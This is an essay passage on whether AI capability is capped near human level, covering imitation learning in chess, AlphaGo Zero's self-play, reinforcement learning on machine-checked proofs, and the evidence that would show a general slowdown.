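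Even a model trained only to imitate people can sometimes play better than they do. When players make different mistakes, their most common move is often better than what any one of them would usually play, though choosing it doesn't remove the mistakes most of them share. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it always chose its most likely move. But a model they trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them.

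Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone who multiplies two large prime numbers can easily write down the product followed by the primes. A model predicting that text sees the product first and has to work out the primes, which may be beyond any human. So training a model to predict human text doesn't limit it to the writer's ability, though nothing guarantees that it will exceed that ability.

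Developers no longer have to rely on imitation. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, starting with random moves. From each position it looked ahead, which usually gave it a better move than its first guess. It then adjusted its first guesses to match what it had found, learned from who won, and played again. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human experts' moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

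Developers can do something similar wherever a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model proves one statement in 1,000. If it tries 10,000 statements, it gets about ten correct proofs, and training on those makes it more likely to succeed next time. Commelin and Glöckle (2022) discussed an early system whose developers kept retraining it on proofs it had found. The proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether or not a human could have written it. OpenAI lists reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward, among the methods behind Astra.

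This method works only if the model occasionally succeeds. A model that would succeed once in a trillion attempts will probably never produce a correct proof to learn from. Improving on easier problems can enable it to solve harder ones, but only if there are problems of intermediate difficulty.

It also needs an easy and reliable way to check results, which much important work lacks. No program can determine whether a research question was worth asking. Human judges can reward work that is better than their own, since people often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had, but they can't reward an idea whose value they fail to see. The imitation argument is therefore weak for games and mathematics and much stronger for work like the projects that Kirgis and colleagues set. If machines stall on such work, the cause may be a shortage of good training signals, which would be a problem for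 their developers to solve and little evidence of how good a mind could be.

### What would count as a general slowdown

Machines now play chess and Go far better than any person, so there is no ceiling just above human level that applies to every task. In mathematics, machines are producing proofs far faster than people did, so the best human rate was not a limit, but it is too early to say how much deeper machines' ideas can go. Machines are now about as good as the best human forecasters, and they are more persuasive than people mainly because they are faster, so there may still be a ceiling just above human level on how good a single forecast or message can be.

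Someone could still argue that a ceiling applies to broad, open-ended thinking but not to narrow tasks. That argument would need evidence that machines had matched the best humans at several unrelated kinds of open-ended work, such as choosing research questions, running a company and designing an unfamiliar machine, and had then improved very little for years. Developers would have to have kept trying hard during those years, with more than one training method. The work would also need obvious room for improvement, since otherwise machines might have stopped improving only because there was nothing left to gain.

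Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers. If the scores rise from 1 or 2 out of 6 past the standard of good human papers, a general ceiling at our level will be very hard to defend. If they reach that standard and stay there while the same models keep improving at mathematics, the idea of a ceiling will deserve much more attention than it does on the record so far.
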